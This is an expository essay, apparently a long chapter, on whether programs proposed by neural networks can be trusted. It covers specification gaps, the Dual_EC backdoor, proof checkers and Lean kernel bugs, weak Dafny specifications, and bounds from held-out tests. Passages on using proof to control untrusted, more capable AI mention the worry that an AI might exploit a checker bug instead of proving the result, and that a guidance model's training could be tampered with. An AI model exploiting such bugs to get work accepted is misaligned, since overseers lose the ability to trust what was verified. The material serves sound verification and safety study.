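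In one of their tasks, the user wants to turn "06/08/2010 and 08/05/2010" into "August 5, 2010". FlashFill's program finds the second date by looking for the word "and" and for something shaped like a date. A human programmer who knew the data might take the ten characters after the first fifteen. Both programs fit the example, but the second fails when a sentence has a different layout. FlashFill picks the more general program because it has no information about later inputs.

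A ranking rule does not change *N*, and even a readable rule can give a bad result. For example, "prefer the last reading" is easy to understand, but it leaves the valve open after a spike.

Gulwani and colleagues also use the chosen program to produce more examples. They run it on all the inputs the user plans to process, then search for a faster or smaller program that gives the same results on them. The extra examples make the specification much tighter but add no information about what the user wanted, so if the first ranking picked the wrong program, the second search will reproduce the mistake.

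### Asking the user

Reducing *N* requires information from outside the system. The obvious way to get it is to find a distinguishing input and ask the user for the right output. If only two outputs are possible, one of them always leaves at least half of the classes, so choosing among the 145 valve rules may take eight questions or more. A question whose answer is a number or text can separate many classes at once. In the study by Peleg and colleagues, an expert who knew the target and picked examples carefully reached the right program by the sixth attempt, starting from 1,663 candidates for the median exercise.

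A system can ask such questions only if it has kept the alternatives. To save time, many synthesisers keep only one program for each set of outputs on the example inputs, which Kudasov describes as standard practice. All passing programs give the same outputs on those inputs, so these synthesisers keep the first one found and discard the others, which a reviewer would want to compare with it.

Many systems also leave the user to come up with the distinguishing input. Peleg and colleagues describe a task in which the program must find the most frequent pair of neighbouring letters in a string. The synthesiser first returns a program that takes the last two letters, then one that takes the second and third, and then one that picks the alphabetically first pair from most of the string. Each time, the user must work out what is wrong and invent a string that exposes it.

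Thirty-two developers, most of them new to the programming language, tested this approach. Those who could respond only with examples averaged about two to three minutes per round, and 28 of their 32 completed sessions ended with the intended program or an equivalent one. Those who could only mark parts of the code as good or bad took about half as long per round, but only 18 of their 24 completed sessions ended correctly. So people sometimes accepted the wrong program even when it was short and they could see the code.

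Some synthesisers also draw conclusions from which examples the user chose. Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, describe the reasoning in three steps:

1. A "literal listener" gives equal probability to every program that fits the example.
2. A "speaker" who has a program in mind picks examples in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then give that program.
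3. A "pragmatic listener" works out which program would most likely have led such a speaker to the example received.

Suppose the engineer wants the "last", "highest" or "rise" rule, and can show what should happen at a steady 95, at 70, 95, 72 or at 70, 78, 85. If the engineer shows the valve shutting at a steady 95, the example fits both "last" and "highest", so the literal listener gives each 50%. But an engineer who wanted "highest" could have shown the valve shutting at 70, 95, 72, which fits no other rule. The speaker model therefore gives the steady 95 example a probability of 3/11 under "highest" and 3/8 under "last". As a result, the pragmatic listener gives "last" 58% and "highest" 42%.

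This inference is sensible if the engineer thought about spikes. But an engineer who never thought of them would show the same example, and the inference would favour the rule that leaves the valve open after a spike.

The calculation is too slow for large languages, so Vaduguru and colleagues trained a neural synthesiser on examples chosen in roughly this way. Eleven participants then used examples to convey 340 regular expressions (patterns that match text) to three versions of the system. The new training raised accuracy by 22.8 percentage points over training on random examples. This gain is useful, but *N* is unchanged and a network still makes the guess.

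### Differences that the outputs do not show

Programs in the same behavioural class can still differ in ways that matter, and Peleg and colleagues prove that examples can never separate them. If a program fits the examples, so does a version that also reverses a list twice. In practice, people commonly accepted a different but equivalent program in place of the intended one. In one task, 10 of the 11 people who worked only with examples did so.

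Redundant steps are mostly a nuisance, but running time can affect safety, since a slow program may shut a valve too late. When Gulwani and colleagues optimised FlashFill's programs for speed, performance improved by an average factor of 1.53 over 701 tasks, and the outputs on the intended inputs stayed the same. Programs that give the same outputs today can also differ in their dependencies. If one does its own arithmetic and another calls an outside library, an update to the library could change the second program's behaviour after the review.

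Numeric constants are harder to judge. Changing one usually changes the outputs, but a reviewer may have no way to tell which outputs are better. The best-known case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards institute NIST published in 2006. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) tells its history.

The algorithm is short and public. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible. The generator holds a secret number *s*. In each round it outputs the *x*-coordinate of *sQ* without its first 16 bits, then replaces *s* with the *x*-coordinate of *sP*.

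Now suppose that someone knows the number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. They see one full output and try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, which gives them the point *sQ*. They multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

The *x*-coordinate of *sP* is the next secret number, so they can predict what the generator produces from then on, including encryption keys.

The standard did not explain where *P* and *Q* came from. In 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a workshop, about the origin of *Q*. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is what an attacker would need. Johnson added that the National Security Agency (NSA) had blocked the idea of generating *Q* in a standard, public way. The final document included instructions for users to make their own points but advised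 against it, and only products with the official points could get government certification.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible back door in 2007. NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm. In 2013, newspapers reported on leaked documents that appeared to confirm the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST then strongly recommended against using the algorithm (NIST, 2013) and removed it from the revised standard (NIST, 2015).

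Readability did help, since outsiders could show from the published algorithm alone that a back door was possible. But they could not learn from it whether anyone had the key. A distinguishing input would not have shown this either, because versions with different values of *Q* give different random numbers on almost every input, and nobody can say which numbers are right. A reviewer who finds an unexplained seed or table of numbers in a synthesised program may have the same problem.

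### Constants from a public procedure

The usual remedy is to derive constants by a procedure that leaves the designer little choice. SafeCurves' *Rigidity*, a web page from 2013, grades elliptic curves by this standard. A curve is "fully rigid" if its designers explained every step, such as choosing the smallest number that meets stated requirements. It is "manipulatable" if a constant comes from hashing an unexplained seed. The hash prevents designers from working backwards from a curve they want, but they can still try many seeds. As the cryptographer M. Scott objected in 1999, if one curve in a million had a secret weakness, an agency could generate a million seeds and publish one that produces a weak curve.

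A public procedure may leave more choice than it seems to. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, set out to plant a harmless stand-in for a weakness, the string "BADA55", in a constant of a new curve. A given curve has about a 1 in 131,000 chance of containing it there. They restricted themselves to procedures that sounded natural, with these options:

- 17 familiar mathematical constants, such as π and cos(1), and their reciprocals
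- about 3 ways to extract digits from a constant
- 10 hash functions
- 9 ways to include a counter
- 12 combinations of input length and byte order
- 8 ways to derive the curve's two coefficients.

Together these make about a million procedures, or 20 bits, and several of them produced the string. The team presented one that starts from cos(1), with a plausible reason for each step. They report that people who see only one procedure find it very hard to imagine that there could be a million others. Taking the smallest suitable number doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the team found hundreds of thousands of curves by varying the requirements in plausible ways.

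The same objection applies to ranking rules. Many rules sound natural, such as "Prefer the last reading, then take the lowest threshold", so someone who has already seen the candidates could pick a rule that selects their favourite. A rule is much better evidence if the designer fixed it before the search began.

*Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) gives a formula for how much such freedom helps an attacker. If each option has an independent chance *ε* of containing a flaw, someone who can choose among *N* options finds a flawed one with probability 1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Suppose a specification leaves 10 bits open, which gives 1,024 classes, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of containing a dangerous fault. A choice made without regard to faults would be faulty 0.1% of the time, while someone looking for a fault would find one 64% of the time. This is a worst case, and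 there is no reason to think that an ordinary guidance model favors faulty programs. But someone might have tampered with its training, and nobody can rule that out by reading the weights.

### When nobody can count the classes

In Python or any other general-purpose language, *N* is usually infinite in principle, because adding a line to any passing program can change its answer for a single input outside the specification. No general method can decide whether two programs agree on every input, either. A reviewer can only put a lower bound on the number of classes, by sampling.

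For example, a reviewer might collect 50 passing programs, run them on a large set of inputs and group those that agree on every input. Programs in different groups behave differently, so six groups mean at least six classes, or 2.6 bits. The true number may be much higher, because programs in the same group may differ on an input that nobody tried. The count depends heavily on the inputs chosen. If the pressure rises steadily in all of them, "last reading above 80" and "highest reading above 80" will end up in the same group.

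If the guidance model wrote all 50 programs and they form a single group, the specification may have settled the behaviour, or the model may just be strongly biased towards it. A model that picks "last reading" 99.9% of the time would use that rule in all 50 programs in 95% of such samples. The reviewer should therefore add candidates from a different model, an unguided search or a human programmer. One passing program that behaves differently from the rest shows that the specification left a choice.

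## Properties that can be proved without trusting the network

A reviewer who can't count the behavioural classes can still prove properties of the program that the system returned. Suppose the engineer requires the valve to shut whenever any reading exceeds 80. The rule "shut if the highest reading is above 80" meets this requirement on every possible input, because if any reading is above 80, the highest one is too. This proof depends only on the rule and the requirement, not on the network, so it would hold wherever the rule came from.

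A check is sound if every program it accepts has the property. Test suites are not sound, so their reliability depends on where the programs come from. If a suite misses one faulty program in 1,000 and the guidance model proposes 10,000 faulty ones, about ten will pass. Many more may pass if the model has learned what the tests cover. A sound check accepts no faulty program, whichever programs the network proposes and however many. It may also reject good programs, but that only wastes search time.

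The relocation argument does not apply to a property that a sound check has established. Even if nobody can explain why the network selected a program, any program that passes the check has the property.

### Proof-carrying code and small kernels

Few useful programs are as simple as the valve rule, so people use software to check the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, credit George Necula's 1998 thesis with the idea of proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. The recipient's computer works out which logical statement must be true of the program, checks every step of the proof, and only then runs the program. If someone has tampered with the program so that it no longer meets the specification, no valid proof exists.

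This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. The recipient still has to trust the specification, the checker, the computer, and the software that turns the program into a logical statement.

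Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, automates much of the proving. The programmer writes a *precondition*, which limits the inputs, and a *postcondition*, which the result must satisfy. As *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains, Dafny translates the program and these annotations into logical conditions for automated reasoning tools to prove. For the valve rule with readings *a*, *b* and *c*, the condition is

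if *a* > 80 or *b* > 80 or *c* > 80, then max(*a*, *b*, *c*) > 80.

The user doesn't have to write a proof, but has to trust more software: the verifier, the solver behind it and the compiler.

Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, keeps the trusted part smaller. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes Lean's kernel as a small component that must check every proof. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the design goes back to Robin Milner, who created the programming language ML so that only a protected set of inference rules could produce a theorem. Nothing outside the kernel, including any language model that writes proofs, can get a false theorem accepted, even if it is faulty or hostile.

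That holds only if the kernel is correct, and in July 2026 Lean's kernel had a bug. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, because that version had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after someone reported the cause.

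Machine Logic is skeptical of independent checkers and reports no known case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. A second checker therefore seems worth having, though it can fail along with the first. Breitner adds that strong models have become very good at finding such bugs, and that people worry an AI might exploit one instead of proving the result. He has not seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to. But if a checker has a bug, a program's origin matters again, because a capable search may find a bug that an honest mistake would almost never trigger.

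Lean's developers responded by proving the checkers correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler or in the software that runs con-leche could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to translate the kernel into Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both kernels.

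Even a perfect kernel doesn't protect someone who misreads what it has checked. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows a nonsensical proof with Lean's blue checkmarks beside it. The cause was a bug in how Lean splits up text, not in the kernel.

### Types, resource limits and sandboxes

Some properties don't need a separate proof for each program, because the language or the machine enforces them. The valve language has no instruction for deleting a file, so no program in it can delete one. A type system also restricts which kinds of values each operation accepts, so it can, for example, stop a program from comparing a pressure with a temperature. The user still has to trust the type checker, the compiler and any outside library the program calls.

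The valve language also has no loops, so every rule finishes after a number of steps that can be counted. In a richer language, Dafny can prove that a program eventually stops, but that proof doesn't limit how long the program takes. A simple timer can cut the program off after ten milliseconds and shut the valve. The engineer then relies on the timer working and on a shut valve being safe, which it would not be if the valve supplied cooling water.

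A sandbox blocks a program's access to files, networks and other programs. In the blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes putting 13 million lines of AI-written proof into a sandbox before compiling them, because such code could in theory delete all the files on the machine. The user still trusts the operating system and the hardware. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about trusting the operating system. With AI assistance, Microsoft researchers reported 59 bugs in the core of Linux and demonstrated eight ways for a user with limited rights to take full control of a machine.

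None of these limits ensures that the valve decision is right. The "rise above 10" rule has the correct types, finishes instantly and stays in its sandbox, but it keeps the valve open when the reading holds steady at 95.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Checked proofs can now support very large results that nobody fully understands. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

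1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including con-leche and con-ron. They worked on an exported copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the source.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein reports a separate check of all 175,187 files. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 declarations behind the result.

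The certificate establishes that the hypothesis is true, given those axioms, without anyone having to examine Claude's weights. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it doesn't explain why the proof works. Alpöge's written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has been writing a readable guide, but the 265-page draft of November 22 still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. The Lean code also doesn't show how Claude and Alpöge found the argument, because it contains only the finished steps, not the abandoned attempts or the reasons for preferring one idea to another.

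Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. The theorems were identical, and all six kernels in Rubinstein's test accepted it. For a mathematician who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, the two versions are interchangeable. But two programs that meet the same specification may behave differently when run, so they may not be interchangeable.

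### Untrusted authors

Tegmark and Omohundro want to use proof to control AI systems far more capable than people. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible, and that a simple, reliable machine can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. They would therefore let an untrusted AI write both the program and the proof, but not the proof-checker. They divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete.

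In 2023 some researchers regarded writing the code and proving it correct as the two hard steps in producing verified programs, and progress on both has since been rapid. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for verified programs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Formal proofs in mathematics can also now be written on a much larger scale. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that people needed about 20 work-years to write the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which has about 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

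Con-leche breaks the rule against AI-written checkers. This seems acceptable because the official kernel checked its consistency proof, but trusting Con-leche still partly depends on trusting that kernel, whose bugs prompted the project.

Tegmark and Omohundro also make the stronger claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI. They reason that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful adversary may find. Even if this is right, a property without a *known* proof may still be true, because the proof may be too long for anyone to find. A proof also covers only a model of the world. The engineer can prove that the rule outputs "shut" at 95, but not that a rusty valve will move. Tegmark and Omohundro know this, and list trustworthy sensors and bounds on the errors of physical models among the problems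 still to solve.

Duede's defence of opaque networks in science also separates producing a result from justifying it, but accepts looser kinds of justification than proof. In one case, geophysicists trained a network to forecast where aftershocks follow an earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85, against 0.583 for the best existing theory. The researchers then found three known physical quantities that explained nearly all the variation in its forecasts. They could justify the improved theory by its consistency with physical principles and its own predictions, without knowing whether the network represented those quantities internally.

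For a synthesised program, this defence covers only what has been independently checked. An unproved conjecture does little harm, but a program also acts on inputs that no proof covers. If the engineer has proved only that the valve shuts above 80, the program still controls a real pipe at 75, where its behaviour comes from the network and has not been proved. Duede accepts a similar limit and holds that opacity does matter when a network's output is itself the basis for a high-stakes decision. He adds that good accuracy on unseen examples usually doesn't provide the justification that most sciences require.

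### When the specification is too weak

The main objection to relying on proof is that the specification may be wrong or incomplete. "Shut if any reading exceeds 80" is in some ways better than the four original cases, because it rules out the "last reading", "mean" and "rise" rules, each of which can leave the valve open when a reading is above 80. But a program that always shuts the valve also meets this requirement, so a verifier will accept it.

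The four cases exclude "always shut", since two of them require an open valve. Of the 145 single-comparison rules that pass the cases, 16 also meet the new requirement. These are the "highest reading above" rules with thresholds from 65 to 80. The proof therefore reduces the network's freedom from 7.2 bits to 4. The network can still affect how early the valve shuts, and so how often it shuts needlessly, but it can't leave the valve open when a reading is above 80.

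If the engineer adds "and leave it open otherwise", the specification allows exactly one output for every input. All programs that meet it then belong to a single behavioural class, so the network can no longer influence the outputs. The specification may still be wrong. If the weld cracks at 78, no verified program will prevent it. The complete specification is also about as long as the rule itself, so the engineer has nearly written the program. Proof saves more work in tasks like sorting, where the right result takes far fewer words to describe than an efficient way to reach it.

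*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) defines these differences precisely. For an input *x* that satisfies the precondition, let *A*(*x*) be the set of outputs the specification allows.

- The specification is *strong* if such inputs exist and *A*(*x*) has exactly one member for each of them.
- It is *weak* if *A*(*x*) has more than one member for some *x*.
- It is *vacuous* if no input satisfies the precondition.

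The engineer's first requirement is weak because it allows both "open" and "shut" for the readings 60, 62, 65. A requirement that applied only when the lowest reading was greater than the highest would be vacuous, because every program would meet it.

People wrote weak specifications long before AI did. Silva and colleagues describe one for IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. The specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so when researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, the broken version still passed verification.

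### Weak specifications in AI-written code

Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 verified Dafny methods, most of them from VeriEquivBench, a benchmark of AI-written code. They proved that 3,323 of the specifications, or 85%, were weak. That share is inflated because the benchmark's creators had asked a language model for one strong and one weak specification per problem. A better measure is the share of specifications labelled strong that were actually weak, which was 70.2% in files with a single method. This may still overstate how often the model fails, since the study left out programs that Dafny could not verify, and strong specifications are generally harder to meet. People also made mistakes, wrongly labelling 19 of 218 specifications as strong in a smaller benchmark.

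One of the mislabelled programs calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition requires only that the answer is not negative, so a program that always returns 0 also passes verification. The original program returns 462, not 0, for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examines a different gap, between how often a verifier accepts programs and what it has proved about them. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved properties such as termination but nothing general about the answer. Only 1.9% had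 a postcondition that referred to a definition in the specification. Vempaty and colleagues attribute this to the example in the prompt, which also had no postcondition, and they criticize the acceptance rate as a metric rather than the system itself.

They also tested their own system, which rejects any program whose postcondition lacks such a reference. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.48% and 14.82% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Faulty tests or translations could explain some of these failures, so the figures only roughly measure bad specifications, but they do show that a formal link to the specification isn't enough.

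Lean has a similar problem with theorem statements. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would come to light when nobody could prove the statement, but a weak program specification is harder to notice because it makes the proof easier. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

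The statement being proved may also be too long for a reader to check. Buzzard cites an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of algebra, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. If a network writes definitions on this scale, the opacity may move into the specification.

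### Checking the specification

The easiest way to check for a weak specification is to try a trivial program, such as "always shut" or "return 0", and see whether the verifier accepts it. DafnyCert does this systematically by making small changes to a verified program, keeping the altered versions that still pass, and running them beside the original on generated inputs. Any input on which the outputs differ is a certificate that the specification is weak. DafnyCert automatically found such certificates for 3,055 of the 3,323 weak specifications.

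To prove that a specification is strong, DafnyCert generates a small test program that calls the original method twice with the same input. Dafny then tries to prove that the results are equal, using only the specification and not the method's code. For "shut if any reading exceeds 80", the proof fails for readings of 60, 62 and 65, since one call might return "open" and the other "shut". Adding "leave open otherwise" to the specification makes the proof succeed. Anyone, including an untrusted AI, may supply either kind of certificate, because a separate validator checks it with Dafny.

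Vempaty and colleagues' check for a reference to the specification takes less than ten milliseconds, but it can reject a sensible postcondition and accept one that refers to a definition that is always true. They therefore also recommend Post2Exe, which turns the postcondition into a program and runs it on right and wrong answers. For example, if the task is to find the maximum of the list 5, 3, 7, a postcondition that accepts 0 is too weak.

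None of these checks can show that 80 is the right threshold, so someone who knows the pipe has to decide that. Even a certificate of strength shows only that the specification picks out one behaviour, which may not be the one the engineer needs.

### Questions without a formal check

A verifier can't answer some other questions because the evidence lies outside the code. Suppose the software that reads the three pressure sensors reports a failed sensor as 0. If all three fail while the pressure is 95, the verified rule will receive three zeros and leave the valve open. To learn whether this can happen, the engineer has to consult manuals, version notes and perhaps the supplier.

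*Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) proposes dividing such questions into narrow claims rather than asking a language model for a single overall verdict. The model looks for evidence for and against each claim, and the method grades the support and the refutation separately as absent, weak or strong. When a claim's grade changes, the method re-examines the claims connected to it. Grades can only rise, so each claim can change at most four times and the process must end.

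The worked example is a program that handles money transfers, using two outside libraries whose source code is unavailable. One library reads the incoming request and the other verifies its signature. At first, the documentation weakly supports the claim that the reading library is safe. Then the model finds that the rest of the program does not validate the data, which prompts a narrower search about the library. That search turns up strong evidence against the claim. The record keeps both grades of evidence, and the analysis ends with strong evidence that the program fails its security goal.

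Mitchell and Wang invented the libraries and security notices for the example, and left a practical implementation and experiments to future work. The grades are also not sound in the way a proof is, because a model may misread a manual and record strong support that no later finding can lower. A person can still inspect the stored evidence and disagree. Reviewers should keep these grades separate from proved properties, because the grades depend on an opaque model's judgement.

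## What held-out tests show

When nobody can prove the property that matters, a reviewer can still run the program on cases with known answers. These cases should be held out, meaning that the guidance model was not given them when it proposed the program. A held-out test can't establish that the program is right on every input, but it can put a likely upper bound on how often the program is wrong, and a reviewer can calculate that bound without understanding the network.

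### How LLM-PV selects a program

LLM-PV, the method from *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, chooses programs by held-out tests alone. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, means picking the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the data.) LLM-PV sets aside half of its 200 labelled examples.

1. A language model sees the other 100 examples and writes a Python function that might explain them.
2. LLM-PV runs the function in a sandbox and discards it if it fails or repeats an earlier proposal.
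3. It counts the function's errors on the 100 held-out examples.
4. After up to five proposals, it returns the function with the fewest held-out errors.

The language model never receives the held-out results, so it can't adapt its proposals to them. The order of its proposals does break ties, because LLM-PV keeps the earlier of two functions with equal errors. If the model proposed "last reading above 80" before "highest reading above 80", and no held-out case distinguished them, the engineer would get "last reading".

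### What the guarantee covers

Proposition 4.1 of the paper gives a limit on the error of the returned program *h*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

error(*h*) ≤ *ε* + 2 √( ln(4*k*/*δ*) / (2*m*) ),

provided that *k* ≥ ln(*δ*/2) / ln(1 − *p*). The terms are:

- error(*h*): the share of inputs on which *h* is wrong, if inputs come from the same source as the examples
- *ε*: the highest error rate at which a program counts as good
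- *p*: the probability that a single proposal from the language model is good
- *k*: the number of proposals
- *m*: the number of held-out examples
- *δ*: the accepted risk that the limit fails, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence.

In the proof, all *k* proposals are bad with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which the condition on *k* keeps below *δ*/2. With probability at least 1 − *δ*/2, every proposal's held-out error is within *a* of its true error, where *a* is the square root term. A good program then has a held-out error of at most *ε* + *a*. The winner's held-out error is no higher, so its true error is at most *ε* + 2*a*.

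The language model affects this argument only through *p*. The paper therefore concludes that the model "need not be trusted as a predictor". It only has to propose a good program often enough for one to turn up, and testing on the held-out examples then identifies it.

With the paper's own settings, the guarantee is weak. For *k* = 5, *m* = 100 and 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.35. Even if *ε* is zero, the guarantee allows the program to be wrong on about 35% of inputs, compared with 50% for random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take about 120,000 held-out examples. The condition on *k* also requires *p*, the share of the model's proposals that are good, to be at least 52%, and nobody knows *p* in advance.

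A program that makes no held-out errors allows a much tighter bound. If its true error rate is *r*, it gets *m* independent cases right with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−*rm*</sup>. The chance that at least one of *k* such programs passes is at most *k*e<sup>−*rm*</sup>. Setting this equal to *δ* and solving for *r* gives

*r* = ln(*k*/*δ*) / *m*.

For five proposals and 100 examples, the bound is ln(100)/100, or about 4.6%. About 460 examples would lower it to 1%. The number of proposals matters little, since 1,000 of them would raise the bound only to 9.9%. The bound doesn't contain *p*, so it holds for any language model, however poor its proposals are.

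### Results on thirteen tasks

The researchers tested LLM-PV on 13 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising palindromes or primes, and measured accuracy on 10,000 further examples. The best version used GPT-5 with tools, which let the model run code while working on a proposal. It scored 100% on ten tasks and 96.9% on a task about graphs. The table compares this version with other methods on five of the tasks, with inputs of 100 digits or bits.

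| Accuracy (%) | Parity of 10 hidden bits | Palindromes | Primes | Shifted primes | SHA-256 parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-PV, GPT-5 with tools | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80.6 | 50.1 |
| LLM-PV, GPT-5 without tools | 50.4 | 50.0 | 52.9 | 64.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5 with tools, giving answers instead of a program | 79 | 91 | 62 | 56 | 46 |
| XGBoost, a standard statistical learner | 49.3 | 83.6 | 61.8 | 59.3 | 50.3 |
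| Fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model | 50.5 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 58.7 | 50.8 |

The figures in the third row come from only 100 test inputs per task, so they could easily be off by several points. Still, the same model did much better when it wrote a program than when it answered directly. Ordinary training failed even with more data. A small network trained on 100,000 examples of the hidden-bit task fitted them all but stayed near 50% on new ones.

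The two weak results in the top row show how much LLM-PV depends on what the language model tends to propose. Shifted primality is the primality task with one extra step, in which the program must first add 47 to the number. For SHA-256 parity, the program must determine whether the output of a standard cryptographic function has an odd number of ones, which takes only a couple of lines of Python. Short programs exist for both tasks, but the model didn't reliably find them. On five ordinary datasets, such as one for predicting income from census records, LLM-PV did about as well as standard methods and came first on one.

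Held-out tests expose failures of this size, since a program that is wrong on 19.4% of inputs has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting all 100 cases right. On the SHA-256 task, five programs that guess would each get about 50 of the 100 held-out cases right, but the best score among the five would average about 56. This is why the bound grows with *k*, and why the researchers needed fresh examples to measure the winner's accuracy. If one program chosen beforehand makes no errors on 10,000 cases, its error rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence.

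### Whether the search can be audited

The experiments give little support to the paper's claim that the search is as open to inspection as the program. The published trace that ends in a primality test came from the ChatGPT website. In the experiments, the model was instructed to output only code, so each run's log contains at most five functions and their errors.

Most of the useful search probably happened before those functions appeared. GPT-5 fully solved one of the 13 tasks without tools and ten with them, and the paper attributes much of this gain to the model writing, running and revising code. The log omits ideas the model dropped, and even a full written trace might not reflect the model's actual reasons. These gaps don't weaken the bound, which depends only on the finished functions and the held-out examples.

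### Failures too rare to show up

Suppose the valve must shut after a pressure spike that has already subsided, and that such spikes occur in 1 of every 10,000 windows of three readings. The "last reading above 80" rule is wrong on exactly those windows. It has about a 99% chance (0.9999<sup>100</sup>) of passing 100 random tests, and about a 37% chance of passing 10,000. The engineer needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, because 0.9999<sup>30,000</sup> is about 5%.

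The bound is still correct, because the rule's error rate is tiny. But if the controller reads a new window every minute, the valve will stay open after a spike about once a week. This failure and a needless shutdown count equally toward the error rate, so the engineer can't judge from it whether the rule is safe.

Choosing the best of several candidates takes far fewer examples than ruling out a rare fault. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) describes a method that assembles programs from ready-made parts and reports that 70 examples were enough to reliably identify the best available program. But if two valve rules behave differently only after a spike has subsided, 70 random windows will almost always give them the same score.

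An engineer who has thought of spikes can find the fault with one test, such as 70, 95, 72. The 30,000 random tests are needed when nobody has anticipated the fault. Recorded spikes from other pipes would also help, as long as the engineer reports those results separately, because a test set full of spikes doesn't reflect how often they occur.

### When the guarantee stops applying

The bound assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the held-out examples. If a new pump makes subsided spikes 100 times as common, the "last reading" rule will be wrong on 1% of windows instead of 0.01%, even though the program and its test results have not changed.

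Half of the examples in the prime-number task are primes, whereas only about 1 in 90 of all 100-digit numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 is prime. Results on the task can therefore understate how often a program's "prime" answers would be wrong on a random sample of those numbers. If a program recognises every prime but also accepts 1% of the other numbers, about 1% of its "prime" answers are wrong on the task's examples, compared with nearly half on the random sample.

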